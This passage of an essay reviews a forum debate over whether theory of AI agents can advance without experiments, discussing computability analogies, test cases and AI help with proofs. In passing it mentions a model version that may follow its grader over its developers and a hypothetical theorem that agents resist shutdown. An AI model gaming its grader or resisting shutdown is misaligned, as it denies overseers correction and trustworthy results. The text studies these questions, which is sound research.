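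He also argues that studying AI reverses the usual direction of science. Physicists observe something and look for the laws behind it, whereas with AI we already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules of the learning algorithms, and want to know what they will produce. He therefore believes that the information he needs is already available but not yet understood.

Knowing the laws is often not enough, however. One commenter compared agents to complex systems, where theorists can prove some general results but have to simulate the rest. In the case of neural networks, theorists knew the full equation for gradient descent, but they started to explain how the curvature of the loss changes during training only after someone had measured it.

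Altair's main analogy is computability theory, the study of what computers can and can't do in principle. Because the theory doesn't depend on what a computer is made of, he thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have worked it out without inventing the transistor. He adds that Alan Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers, and surely ran no experiments for his 1936 paper. Commenters pointed out that Turing was instead trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert.

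This correction doesn't weaken the analogy much, because computability still shows that a good definition can come before the machines it describes. A more serious problem for the analogy is that Turing had a familiar example to analyse, a person calculating with pencil and paper, and other mathematicians reached equivalent definitions from different starting points. Their agreement was evidence that they had found the right concept. Theorists have defined agents in terms of consistent preferences, AIXI's prior and other ideas, but these definitions are not equivalent. As one critic said, computation may also have been unusually easy to formalise, and people remember it for that reason.

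Altair's other examples offer less support. Cosmologists can't rerun the early universe, but they have detailed observations of what it left behind. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor succeeded on the first attempt partly because they had measured many smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction.

### Selective history and available test cases

Altair's most persistent critic argued that such lists are selective, because people remember that Einstein was confident in his theory before astronomers tested it and forget the many elegant theories that turned out to be useless. A defender replied with more successes, including Galileo's thought experiments, information theory, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would consist of an irregular crystal, and added that most experiments also lead nowhere, so a high failure rate isn't a special problem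 for theory. The critic answered that scientists had needed experiments and observations to correct or discard these ideas.

The examples show that people can develop concepts by thought alone, but could rarely tell that way which ones to keep. The practical question is how long to develop a theory before testing it. Altair's position on this was milder than his essay had suggested. He explained that by "experiments" he had not meant every kind of contact with reality, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic. He said that after a little over three years he had no theory definite enough to test, and might need a few more years to find one.

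Another commenter compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because its distinctive effects appear only at energies far beyond any experiment. Altair rejected the comparison, saying that he wants a theory of agents in general that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. That makes the analogy unfair to the field's prospects, but it also means that researchers don't have string theorists' excuse for a lack of tests, because people and language models are easy to study.

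The critic's best argument was that if a theory of agents doesn't apply to people or current AI models, it is hard to see why it would apply to the first dangerous AI system, which will probably resemble current models more than an ideal agent. Experiments can test how well a given system fits the description of an agent. Buchanan and Foster tested this for economic preferences and found that changing only the order of the options could change a model's choice. The late version of o3 is another possible test case, because a theory of agents should predict when a system will follow its grader instead of its developers.

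One commenter had expected from theory that language models would predict the output of random computer programs reasonably well without special training, and apparently they do. The task is related to AIXI's prior. He called the evidence very loose, and it concerns prediction more than agency, but it shows that mathematical work of this kind can be tested on current models.

### Proofs and definitions

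If proving theorems were the main obstacle, AI might soon remove it. In *Math 2.0* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes the start of an era of "proof abundance", in which people can use AI to solve many open problems relatively quickly, increasingly often without special expertise. He thinks this is partly because computers can check whether a proof is correct. But he regards solving problems as only a proxy for the longer-term goals of mathematics, and thinks it has become a bad one now that proofs are plentiful.

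Agent foundations depends heavily on those other goals, because its researchers are still looking for the right definitions. Bessis gives an example from his own mathematics in *The fall of the theorem economy*. As soon as he thought of one of his theorems, he knew that it was true and that the proof would be straightforward. The hard part had been sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state.

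In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a 2026 forum thread, one theorist reported a similar division in his team's work. Language models were good at finding known results, sometimes completed dense but conceptually simple proofs, and often wrote useful code. For anything novel, they were "almost always useless". Asked later about newer models, he said AI had greatly sped up the team's programming but otherwise still served mostly as a better search engine. Another participant, who was still testing the newest models, had found them better at what earlier ones already did fairly well. This is one team's experience, and the tools are improving quickly.

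Proofs can still help with definitions indirectly, by revealing their flaws. Leike and Hutter's theorems exposed a weakness in the definition of AIXI in this way. If AI could work out the consequences of a proposed definition in an afternoon, theorists could discard bad definitions much faster. But a proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from a definition. It would accept a valid proof that every agent of a certain kind resists being switched off, whether or not any language model was an agent of that kind.
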